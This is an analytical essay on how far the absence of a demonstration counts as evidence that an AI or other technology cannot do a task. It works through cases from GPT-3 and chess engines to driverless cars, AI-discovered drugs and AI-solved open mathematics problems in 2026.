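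The same mistake would have distorted a forecast made before GPT-3. Suppose someone in early 2020 thought it 50% likely that a model like GPT-3 was feasible for $20 million. If they assumed rich companies would almost surely have tried, they might have used the same values as for the earlier commercial task and lowered their estimate to 26%. But suppose only five companies could afford the attempt and each had a 5% chance of trying. Then *a* is 23% (1 − 0.95^5), and the estimate falls only to 46%. How likely the companies were to try depended on what their researchers believed, and an outsider could have learned a good deal about that from their papers and public arguments.

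After a first success, *a* rises for everyone else. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one secret about the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. If nobody had matched GPT-3 five years after its release, that would have been far stronger evidence that such models are hard to build than the lack of one before 2020.

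### Step-by-step prompts

Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3, later said that OpenAI had been surprised to find that GPT-3 could write Python code, and had learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites. Andy Matuschak's notes, *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quote the remark and describe another late discovery, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is made to write out its reasoning before it answers.

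In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed how much this could help. Without retraining the models, they put a few worked examples in the prompt, with the reasoning written out. On a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM model went from 18% correct to 57%, and a version of GPT-3 went from 16% to 47%.

These tests used a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further. Everyone had missed this ability for two years only if the original 2020 model also improved.

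Takeshi Kojima and colleagues tested both versions of the model in 2022 on simpler arithmetic problems. Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" raised the later version's accuracy from 18% to 79%. The original 2020 model improved by less and remained far less accurate. So some of the ability was there in 2020, and OpenAI's extra training accounts for much of the rest.

A tester in 2020 who asked GPT-3 only for answers would have had a low *s* without knowing it, because the better prompt was not yet a standard method.

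### Modern chess programs on old computers

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chips made specially for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked whether an ordinary home computer of the time could have beaten him with better software.

Hippke used Stockfish 8, which came out in 2016. In a 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke had the program play a copy of itself that had half as much time, then kept halving the time. The first halving lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points, but the last lowered it by 335, because a program that can examine only a few thousand positions per move misses a lot. Hippke then used speed measurements from old processors to work out how many positions each could have examined.

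By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer. Home chess programs did not reach that level until about 2006, on much faster computers. The first version of the study put the date at 1994, but it used a rougher measure of processor speed.

Memory makes the result less certain. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, a discussion on a chess-programming forum, hobbyists said that Stockfish normally uses 128 megabytes, while home computers in the early 1990s often had 4 to 8. They still guessed that a later version of Stockfish would be rated 2900 to 2950 on a slow computer from about 1995, slightly above Kasparov. Faster hardware does much less for old software. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 1990s program called Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish.

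Programmers had given chess plenty of attention. They held regular championships and had every reason to publicise a win, so *a* and *p* were both close to 1. Someone in 1997 who also set *s* at 0.8 would have lowered their estimate of the chance that a home computer could play at Kasparov's level from 50% to 17%. But the hardware could have done it, and skilled people with strong incentives had missed about ten years' worth of improvement.

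The hardware in 1997 was good enough, but a sponsor with a reasonable budget might still not have been able to buy the improved software. Stockfish's developers test each change by having the program play thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of the time. They also built on two decades of other people's ideas.

### Driverless cars

Companies spent far more on driverless cars than OpenAI spent on GPT-3, and for years they had no driverless service to offer. In 2005 a car from Stanford University drove itself 132 miles through the desert to win a contest run by the US military's research agency. Google started its own project in 2009 and had spent $1.1 billion by the end of 2015, more than 70 times Jones's estimate of GPT-3's cost.

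Executives kept predicting that driverless cars would arrive soon. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. General Motors planned to start a driverless taxi service in 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise, postponed it, and gave up on driverless taxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

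Google's project, renamed Waymo, was the first to open a driverless ride service to the public, near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

An observer in 2018 could have soundly argued that existing systems weren't good enough to run a taxi service, because otherwise one of these companies would have launched one. Many rich companies were trying, they wanted publicity, and no one could hide a taxi service from its customers. But the argument applied only to the systems of 2018, and anyone who concluded that driverless taxis were decades away was proved wrong within two years.

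The date also depends on what counts as a demonstration. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel. His ride showed that a car could complete a trip on public roads without a driver, five years before anyone sold such trips to the public. A forecaster who waited for a taxi service would have recognised the ability late, but it would also have been wrong to conclude from Mahan's ride that taxis were about to arrive.

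Driving took so long partly because mistakes can kill people. A reader of Jones's post contrasted this with text, where someone can easily fix an error. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better than that. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo could compare injury rates sooner.

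### A drug that has not had time to succeed

As of early December 2026, no regulator had approved a drug found by generative AI. Drug companies would profit enormously from a faster way to find drugs, and approvals are public, so the lack of any approval might look like strong evidence that the method doesn't work.

The lack of an approved drug discovered with AI is very weak evidence that AI can't discover one, because approval takes so long. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a protein to target in a fatal form of lung scarring and a molecule that acts on it, now called rentosertib. The company had chosen the molecule by early 2021. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.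 Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that regulators usually require. The lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if all went well.

Even if rentosertib is an excellent drug, its approval would come about nine years after Insilico chose it. The chance of an approved drug by 2026 was close to zero whether or not generative AI is good at finding drugs, so the likelihood ratio for the absence of one is close to 1.

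The lack of an approval would become informative once the trials had time to finish. Suppose ten drugs found this way entered human trials in 2022. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter trials is eventually approved. If these drugs are no better than usual, the chance that none is approved by the time all the trials end is 0.9^10, or 35%. If AI doubles each drug's chance, it is 0.8^10, or 11%. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely at the start, ten failures would lower the probability that AI doubles the chance of approval from 50% to 24%. Until the trials end, their intermediate results are better evidence than the lack of an approval. The trial in 71 patients is modest evidence in rentosertib's favour, since a small, short trial can easily overstate a benefit.

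### Sudden jumps and neglected goals

If feasible things often go undone because nobody is trying to do them, a first serious attempt should sometimes produce a very large jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which began in 2015, looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends, from the size of ships to the speed of messages. The researchers measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it equalled. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and suddenly rose by 200, they counted 100 years of progress.

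*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Of the trends it examined, 32% contained at least one such jump. That figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to have jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, examined a broader set of 50 technologies and found a big jump in 12. Its author guessed that only a third of those jumps would turn out to be real on closer inspection, which would leave 8% of the technologies with one.

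Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts called product features, meaning useful qualities that are not the product's main purpose. A ship's size is one, since the owner mostly wants to carry cargo cheaply. Counting smaller and less certain jumps, the 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends measured something closer to a product's main purpose, and they averaged 0.3.

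We would expect this if people seldom try hard to improve a product's secondary qualities. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, because it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive.

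The second transatlantic telegraph cable is the clearest example of a delay caused by a lack of money. The first cable had worked for about a month in 1858, so everyone knew a cable could work. The next working cable came eight years later, and Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. One businessman, Cyrus Field, led all five attempts to lay a cable and kept raising money for them.

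High-temperature superconductors show how a shared belief can hold back even a field that people care about. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Physicists had raised the record temperature slowly since 1911, and they thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a year later a related material worked at over 90 kelvin. The jump equaled about 140 years of progress at the old rate. Researchers had previously concentrated on metals and alloys, so their decades of failure to pass 30 kelvin were much weaker evidence of a limit than you would expect from the number of experiments.

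Other jumps happened even where people were already putting in plenty of effort. The *Daily Mail* offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and several teams were competing for it when John Alcock and Arthur Brown succeeded in 1919. They crossed about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ships. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The atomic bomb was also a huge jump, and it cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. The physicist Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could make one without turning the country into a gigantic factory. Edward Teller recalled, in a passage Gwern quotes, that Bohr later told him the Americans had done just that.

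AI Impacts did not settle whether more effort makes progress smoother, and Grace lists it as an open question. The size of a jump also depends on how we extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if we assume ship size was growing steadily, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if we assume growth was already accelerating.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

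Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that when many people are trying to do something, and a slightly worse version is easier and nearly as valuable, someone will usually produce the worse version first. On this view, AI that transforms the economy will come after AI that is somewhat less capable but already very profitable. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's prediction that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He gave about a one-in-three chance that the change would be faster.

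Board games fit the argument fairly well. AI Impacts found that the best chess program was never more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. Go had attracted much less investment before DeepMind started working on it, and Christiano's best guess was that DeepMind's strongest Go program was about ten years ahead of schedule.

Yudkowsky, who debated the question with Christiano in 2021, objected that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries with them. It is also hard to tell which field is crowded. Many people had worked on flight before the Wright brothers, but most who succeeded had used balloons, and few had worked on powered aeroplanes. Likewise, thousands of researchers worked on language processing in 2019, but very few were trying to train one enormous model on general text. A forecaster who estimated *a* for the whole field would have failed to predict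 GPT-3.

Christiano's argument suggests also looking for near misses when a demonstration is missing, because people in a crowded field should produce them before they succeed. Driverless cars had many, including trips with a safety driver, trips in a few easy suburbs and Mahan's single ride. If many companies have been working on a task and none can do even an easier version, the task is probably well beyond current systems. If they can do the easier version and each new system does it better, the full task may be close. In a neglected field, the lack of near misses is uninformative.

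### What the cases suggest for the three factors

The chance of a serious attempt, *a*, depended at least as much on belief as on money. Google could easily have afforded to train GPT-3, but its parent company spent over $1 billion on self-driving cars instead. When most experts doubt an idea, an *a* of about 0.2 is easier to defend than 0.9, even if several companies could easily pay for the attempt. Evidence that someone tried should raise *a*.

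Competent people can also have a lower *s* than they think, as the chess programmers and the users of GPT-3 did. In a field where researchers find better methods every year, 0.5 may be a more sensible starting value than 0.8. For the earlier commercial task, with *a* and *p* still at 0.9, that change would raise the probability of feasibility after an absence from 26% to 37%. A higher value is reasonable in a mature field such as driverless cars in 2018, where many teams had tried different approaches and published their near misses.

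These cases are a poor guide to secrecy, because successes that companies still keep secret can't appear in a list of known cases. The only result known to have been held back for long was Gopher, which DeepMind announced within about a year. The low values of *p* suggested earlier for sensitive work should therefore stand. For a drug or anything else that needs a long test, *p* may be almost zero for years.

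None of this is precise. Even if someone had picked five neglected tasks at random and four had turned out to be feasible, the true share of feasible tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. These cases are famous rather than randomly chosen, so they are weaker evidence than that. The dates also depend on hindsight. People can say that the means for GPT-3 existed in 2018 only because they now know which means mattered.

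A better sample would start with a list of tasks drawn up before anyone knew which ones AI could do, and would record the failures along with the successes. Mathematicians have kept lists of open problems for more than a century, so AI's recent work on those problems comes closer to such a sample.

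## A worked case: AI and open problems in mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, liked to ask guests who worked on AI why language models, which had memorised most of what people have written down, hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would have stumbled on a medical cure by now. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog of the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, repeats a quip from 2023 in reply: "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." By the time of the post, the writer found this "less clear".

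Patel suspected that the models lacked an ability, while the explanation in the quip was a lack of attempts. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern thought both explanations might be true. Models stop learning once developers finish training them, which could be a limitation. They also work only on the question they are given, whereas a person's mind wanders between unrelated facts all day and occasionally hits on an idea. Gwern guessed that a comparable background search could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use, and that few customers would pay so much for an occasional insight.

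Sean Goedecke considered two more possible explanations, that models needed to do physical experiments or that nobody had built the right scaffold. Goedecke pointed out that the need for experiments couldn't explain the lack of progress in mathematics. Mathematics is therefore a good field for examining Patel's question. It needs no laboratory, a computer can check many of the answers, and people wrote down the open problems long before anyone knew which ones AI could solve.

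### A forecast from early 2025

The formula needs a narrower claim than "AI can make discoveries". Suppose the claim is that the best chatbot of early 2025 could settle an open problem worth a paper in a good journal, without a mathematician's guidance and with at most $10,000 of computing.

Tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously by then, but very few had spent thousands of dollars setting one to work on an open problem. Many mathematicians thought the models made too many errors to be useful, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AI companies would have gained prestige from a proof but couldn't have sold it. A forecaster might therefore have put the chance of a serious attempt, *a*, at 0.3. The chance of success, *s*, could be 0.5, since people were still learning how to use the models. *p* could be 0.9, since a success would bring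 fame.

The product is 0.135, so the missing discovery multiplies the odds by 0.865. Someone who started at 50% should have dropped to 46%, and someone who started at 10% to 9%. The starting probability mattered far more than the missing discovery, and ordinary tests gave good reason to start low. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024.

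A low estimate of what the models of early 2025 could do was a poor guide to what their successors could do. In March 2025 the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 of computing each. The odds were 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour, so Besiroglu needed a 25% chance of winning to break even, and thought the true chance was a little under 50%. Litt conceded in August 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. No AI had yet written such a paper, but Litt now thought it was only a matter of time.

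### The results of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Few people had expected this so soon. Contest problems have known answers, unlike open problems, but mathematicians who had ignored the models began to try them on research.

Many of these attempts concerned questions left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, had been collecting the questions on a website since 2023, and the list eventually passed 1,200. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college without a degree, began giving batches of them to GPT-5.2 in December. The model made no progress when they told it that nobody knew the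 answer, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. On Christmas morning they announced a solution, and within hours another user found that Erdős had published one in 1977. In January they solved a different problem, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

That same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running the company's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. Bloom was surprised that, up to the spring of 2026, most new results came from hobbyists and students using public models, although several companies with stronger internal models were interested in the problems.

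On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. As Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains, he arranged the points in a square grid and scaled it so that many of the diagonals had length one. The number of unit-distance pairs in this grid grows only barely faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and mathematicians believed this for 80 years. More precisely, he conjectured that the maximum is below *n*^(1+ε) for any positive ε, however small, once *n* is large enough.

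OpenAI's model built a more complicated grid in a space of many dimensions and projected it onto the plane. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that this construction gives at least about *n*^1.014 pairs, so the conjecture is false. The improvement doesn't show up in small examples, because the extra factor, *n*^0.014, reaches 10 only when *n* is about 10^71.

People had missed the counterexample partly because they thought the conjecture was true. Jacob Tsimerman, then also at Toronto, had briefly considered a similar approach, but dropped it because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. The construction also required algebraic number theory, which few people interested in the problem knew well. Eighty years without a counterexample was therefore weaker evidence for the conjecture than it looked.

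More results followed in July. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when certain algebraic formulas can be run backwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old claim about ways of covering a network with loops. The prompt told the model not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

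On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. One showed that balls can't fill a space of very many dimensions as densely as earlier bounds allowed. Another showed that some groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, can't be approximated by finite ones in a particular sense. Mathematicians had wondered for years whether all groups could be. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems, and that it had not yet solved any of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a reward of $1 million each.

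One of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was resolved in November by a Claude-assisted proof listed on AIAIAI.FYI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong analysis by the user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. By the same count, mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in one year.

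The unit distance result left open the possibility that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it. But OpenAI's next results included proofs of general statements, such as the cycle double cover conjecture and a theorem about two-player quantum games.

### Asking an older model

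Soon after the May announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got the same disproof from GPT-5.5 Pro, which anyone could buy. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel read the transcript and described it in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*.

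Hoel argued that OpenAI should have tried its older models before presenting the result as a sign of progress. Without that test, the result could be explained by the company searching many problems, picking one that happened to be easy for AI, or prompting the model better than anyone had before. Hoel was sure that some earlier version could never have found the disproof, but said nobody knew which. Brown replied that the new model's real contribution was to make such discoveries easier.

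Both positions make sense once the claim includes a price. Suppose that each attempt costs $1,000 and that the new model succeeds half the time, roughly the rate OpenAI's chart showed for its largest budget. A disproof then costs $2,000 on average. If the older model succeeds once in 100 attempts without a hint, a disproof from it costs $100,000 on average. Hoel would be right that the older model could do it, and Brown would be right that the new one had changed what was affordable. Ma's single success isn't enough to estimate the older model's success rate.

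The hint contained no mathematics, but it was valuable because it indicated whether to look for a proof or a disproof, when most experts were looking for the opposite. People who don't know the answer can still imitate the hint by telling a model in one attempt that a conjecture has a known proof, and in another that it has a known disproof. Barreto and Price had been using a similar trick since December. Trying both versions on the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August would take 1,304 attempts. At $50 each, they would cost about $65,000, plus the work of throwing out the wrong proofs. A company could easily have paid for this.

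The August results allowed a broader comparison. Alpöge gave all ten problems to Fable, which solved five within a day with a generic prompt and no internet access. Only one of the five solutions used essentially the same argument as Astra's, so leaks are an unlikely explanation. Other users got proofs of the result about groups from both Fable and Sol in an ordinary chat window, though leaks are harder to rule out there. Altogether, models already on sale solved six of the ten problems.

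The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent years on one of the problems that Fable solved, which concerns games played with quantum devices. About a month before OpenAI's announcement, Yuen gave the problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress. That failure was evidence only about GPT-5.5 and how Yuen used it.

Still, five out of ten overstates what Fable would have done unaided, because Alpöge knew that an AI model could solve these particular problems. Suppose Fable can solve 3% of major open problems at a given price. Someone who chose problems at random would need about 33 attempts for each success, while Alpöge needed two. Knowing which problems to try would then have reduced the number of attempts by a factor of about 17. Mowshowitz makes a similar point and adds that people who tried Fable or Sol on problems nobody had solved succeeded much less often.

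The mathematician Elliot Glazer thought that Astra was not a large advance over Sol and that the ten results reflected a "concerted elicitation effort". Mowshowitz thought outsiders couldn't yet tell whether he was right. To find out, someone had to give several models the same unsolved problems under the same conditions.

### Announcements without a denominator

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, explained what was wrong with the existing evidence. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists his four complaints, all of which apply to the August results.

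Companies announce their successes but not their failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. Brown admitted to failed attempts but didn't say how many. Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried, which would mean at least 200 to 1,000 attempts.

Companies also leave out much of the cost. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at "roughly $2,000" at Sol's prices. OpenAI's wording makes this the total for all ten solutions, or about $200 each, and Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also gives it as the total. Willison (2026) took it to be the price of each solution. At the prices OpenAI later set for Astra, which were nearly twice Sol's, each solution would cost about $400. If there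 were 200 to 1,000 attempts in total and the failures cost as much as the successes, each of the ten results cost $8,000 to $40,000 at Astra's prices.

Tao's third complaint is that outsiders don't know how much mathematicians helped. A well-chosen prompt can contain a lot of insight, and OpenAI didn't publish its prompts in August.

The last complaint is contamination, meaning that part of the solution may already have been in the model's training data. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American that the result on packing balls depended on an argument from a 2016 paper Miller had co-written. The result on groups combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. The earlier papers didn't contain the full solutions, so the theorems were still new. But OpenAI had at first said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least ten years, which made the model's contribution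 look larger than it was.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had compared different models on the same problems, which was also Hoel's objection.

### A controlled test

To meet these objections, Epoch AI and Bloom built a test called FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most had attracted a lot of attention from mathematicians. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports Bloom's estimate that AI had so far solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

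A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It works alone, without internet access, but with mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's older models, GPT-5.5 and Sol, resolved none.

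Astra's 68 attempts cost about $20,000 in total, or roughly $10,000 for each of its two solutions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement reports that the same model scored 98% on an older Epoch AI test of very hard problems with known answers. That score was a poor guide to how many open problems the model could solve.

Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none, which is weak evidence that Astra is better than any one of them. By the rule of three, a model that fails all 68 problems could still have a true success rate of about 4%, which is higher than Astra's score.

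Repeated attempts make the difference between Astra and the other four models much clearer. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again on many of the conjectures, with varying budgets and setups. It resolved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, and no attempt cost more than $271. The other four models had each failed both problems. We exclude Astra's first success on each problem, because those successes are why we are looking at these two. That leaves Astra with eight successes in eight attempts and the others with none in eight. If all the models had been equally good at each problem, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in 4,000 times. The setups weren't identical, but at about $300 these two problems seem to have needed the newer model.

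With the extra attempts, Astra resolved three more conjectures, bringing the total to five, but the bill for all attempts passed $220,000. The last three solutions cost about $67,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each for the first two.

One of the three was problem 1 on Bloom's list, which Erdős had first considered in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for *n* numbers the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. It succeeded in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384, so neither would have succeeded under a strict limit of $300.

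Astra resolved each of the other two in only one of three attempts. A single attempt at each would probably have missed them both.

Adamczewski and Bloom also report 172 failed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, or about three each. Three failures on one problem are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, so these results are not strong evidence that the conjectures are beyond Astra.

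Later results confirmed that those failures were weak evidence of what AI couldn't do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI's own attempts had failed to resolve twelve of the 17. Only seven of the conjectures those attempts left unresolved were outside the group of 56, so Astra had already failed two or more times on at least five of the twelve. The list doesn't show how much of this progress came from better models and how much from more spending.

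The requirement to write proofs in Lean probably also lowered the scores. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. Others later translated it into Lean, which took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the disproof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A model could have found that argument and still scored zero on Epoch AI's test. Failures on the test are therefore better evidence about whether a model can produce a checked proof for $300 than about whether it can find the idea.

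### Ability or attention

Patel was probably right that the models of early 2025 lacked the ability. They came before the Olympiad results, and even the models of a year later could solve mostly minor problems. But nobody has published a test of the early 2025 models on the problems of 2026 with today's prompts and budgets, so Hoel's question about when the ability first appeared has no answer yet.

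By the summer of 2026 the quip was closer to the truth. Fable and Sol could already solve several major problems before OpenAI showed that Astra could, but hardly anyone had asked them to. Bloom writes that mathematicians, too, had forgotten many of the Erdős problems AI solved, and that the solutions were often simple changes to well-known techniques. But forgetting can't explain why the unit distance conjecture and two of the Erdős problems that Astra solved in August had stayed open. Bloom describes all three as famous in their fields, with many papers already written about them. Those problems had lacked serious attempts with a capable model.

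Poor attempts also account for some of the delay. Models gave up when they learned that a problem was unsolved, and a prompt that misled or encouraged them was enough to improve their results. The policy analyst Dean Ball suspects that models underestimate themselves because they were trained on web pages about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. If he is right, they weren't deliberately holding back, and nothing in the mathematical results suggests that they were.

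Companies delayed announcing some successes but seem to have had little reason to withhold them permanently. OpenAI announced the cycle double cover proof to coincide with Sol's full public release, and it published the ten Astra results together, before outsiders could use the model. Someone who concluded from OpenAI's silence in late July that its best system couldn't produce such results would have been proved wrong within days.

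More money helped, but it didn't replace a better model. In Epoch AI's test, spending 11 times as much raised the number of problems Astra solved from two to five. The four other models solved none at $300 per problem, the same budget with which Astra solved its first two. Nobody has published what Fable or Sol would solve with $220,000, and that comparison would be the best evidence of how far money alone can go.

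### Why mathematics may be unusual

An unreliable model can still be very productive in mathematics, because checking proofs is cheap. Suppose a model's proposals are right once in 100 tries. A hundred attempts at $300 each cost $30,000, and if the proofs are written in Lean, a computer can pick out the correct one for almost nothing. If the proposals were drugs and a first small trial of each cost $5 million, testing all 100 would cost $500 million. Few sponsors would pay that, and the drug that works would remain undiscovered even if the model were as good at pharmacology as at number theory.

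Easy checking probably also made the models better at mathematics, because developers can automatically grade millions of practice attempts. In a field without such grading, a discovery may be missing because nobody has asked a model to look for it, or because the models have had much less training. We can't tell from the mathematical results which explanation is more common in other fields, so we can't infer that models could produce similar results in biology or history if someone asked.

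Quanta Magazine notes that Erdős worked mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been easier for language models than other branches of mathematics. People still have to read proofs that aren't written in Lean to check them, and Bloom describes AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody is ever going to read. One of these papers could contain a correct solution that nobody has noticed.

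Mathematicians had also already written down the questions. Litt, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, says that finding the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. Patel had asked why models didn't notice new connections by themselves, and the successes of 2026 came mostly from people giving models problems that someone had posed years before. The kind of search Gwern described, in which a model looks for connections nobody has asked about, costs more, and there is no list of problems against which to check its progress.

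## Paying for the missing demonstration

Nobody knows how many of the open problems of 2026 an older model could have solved, because nobody has paid to find out. When it's unclear what a missing demonstration means because nobody has paid for an attempt, paying for one is often better than reasoning further.

For the earlier task without customers, such as reading Bronze Age seals, the missing demonstration left the probability of feasibility at 48%, because it was unlikely that anyone had seriously tried. Suppose a sponsor pays a competent team for an attempt that would succeed 80% of the time if the task is feasible, and promises to publish the result either way. The team has a 38% chance (0.48 × 0.8) of succeeding, which would show that the task is feasible. If the team fails, the odds of feasibility fall to a fifth of their previous value, from 0.928 to 0.186, and the probability drops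 to about 16%, a further 32 points after the two-point drop from the missing demonstration.

The value of this information depends on the decision it would change. Suppose an archive wants to transcribe a collection of old ledgers. Hiring people would cost $500,000. An AI system would cost $300,000 to set up, and if it didn't work, the archive would still have to pay people afterwards. With a 48% chance that the system works, going straight to AI would cost $560,000 on average, so the archive should hire people. A successful test would change that decision and save $200,000. The test has a 38% chance of succeeding, so the archive should be willing to pay up to about $77,000 for it.

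If people charged $5 million, the test would be worth nothing, because the archive should try the AI system whatever the test showed. Even after a failed test, a 16% chance of avoiding the $5 million bill would be worth more than $300,000.

A test is also worth less when rich companies have probably tried the task already. For the earlier commercial task, at 26%, a test has at most a 21% chance of success, and less if the new team repeats the old teams' mistakes.

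A regulator worried about a dangerous ability might find 16% too high. A second failure by an equally good and independent team would lower the figure to under 4%.

### What $7,500 bought

An attempt can be cheap if people have already built most of what it needs. In March 2025, at the first of its two hacking contests, Palisade Research offered AI teams only $7,500 in prizes. Petrov and Volkov had picked 20 puzzles, expecting an older Palisade agent to solve about half of them. Of the 403 teams that registered, most of them human, 158 solved at least one puzzle. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 puzzles, while Palisade's older agent solved 14. If Palisade had tested only that agent, it would have reported a success rate of 70% instead of 95%.

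The prize can't have paid for all of this work. CAI, the agent that had taken about 500 hours to design, cost $50,000 at $100 an hour. Its developers must have had other reasons to build it, and the contest gave them a reason to show what it could do.

The harder contest a week later drew more than 8,000 human teams but only two AI teams, CAI's and Palisade's own. If CAI had not entered, the best AI score would have been Palisade's 5 challenges out of 62 instead of CAI's 20, and many readers would have taken 5 as the limit of what AI could do.

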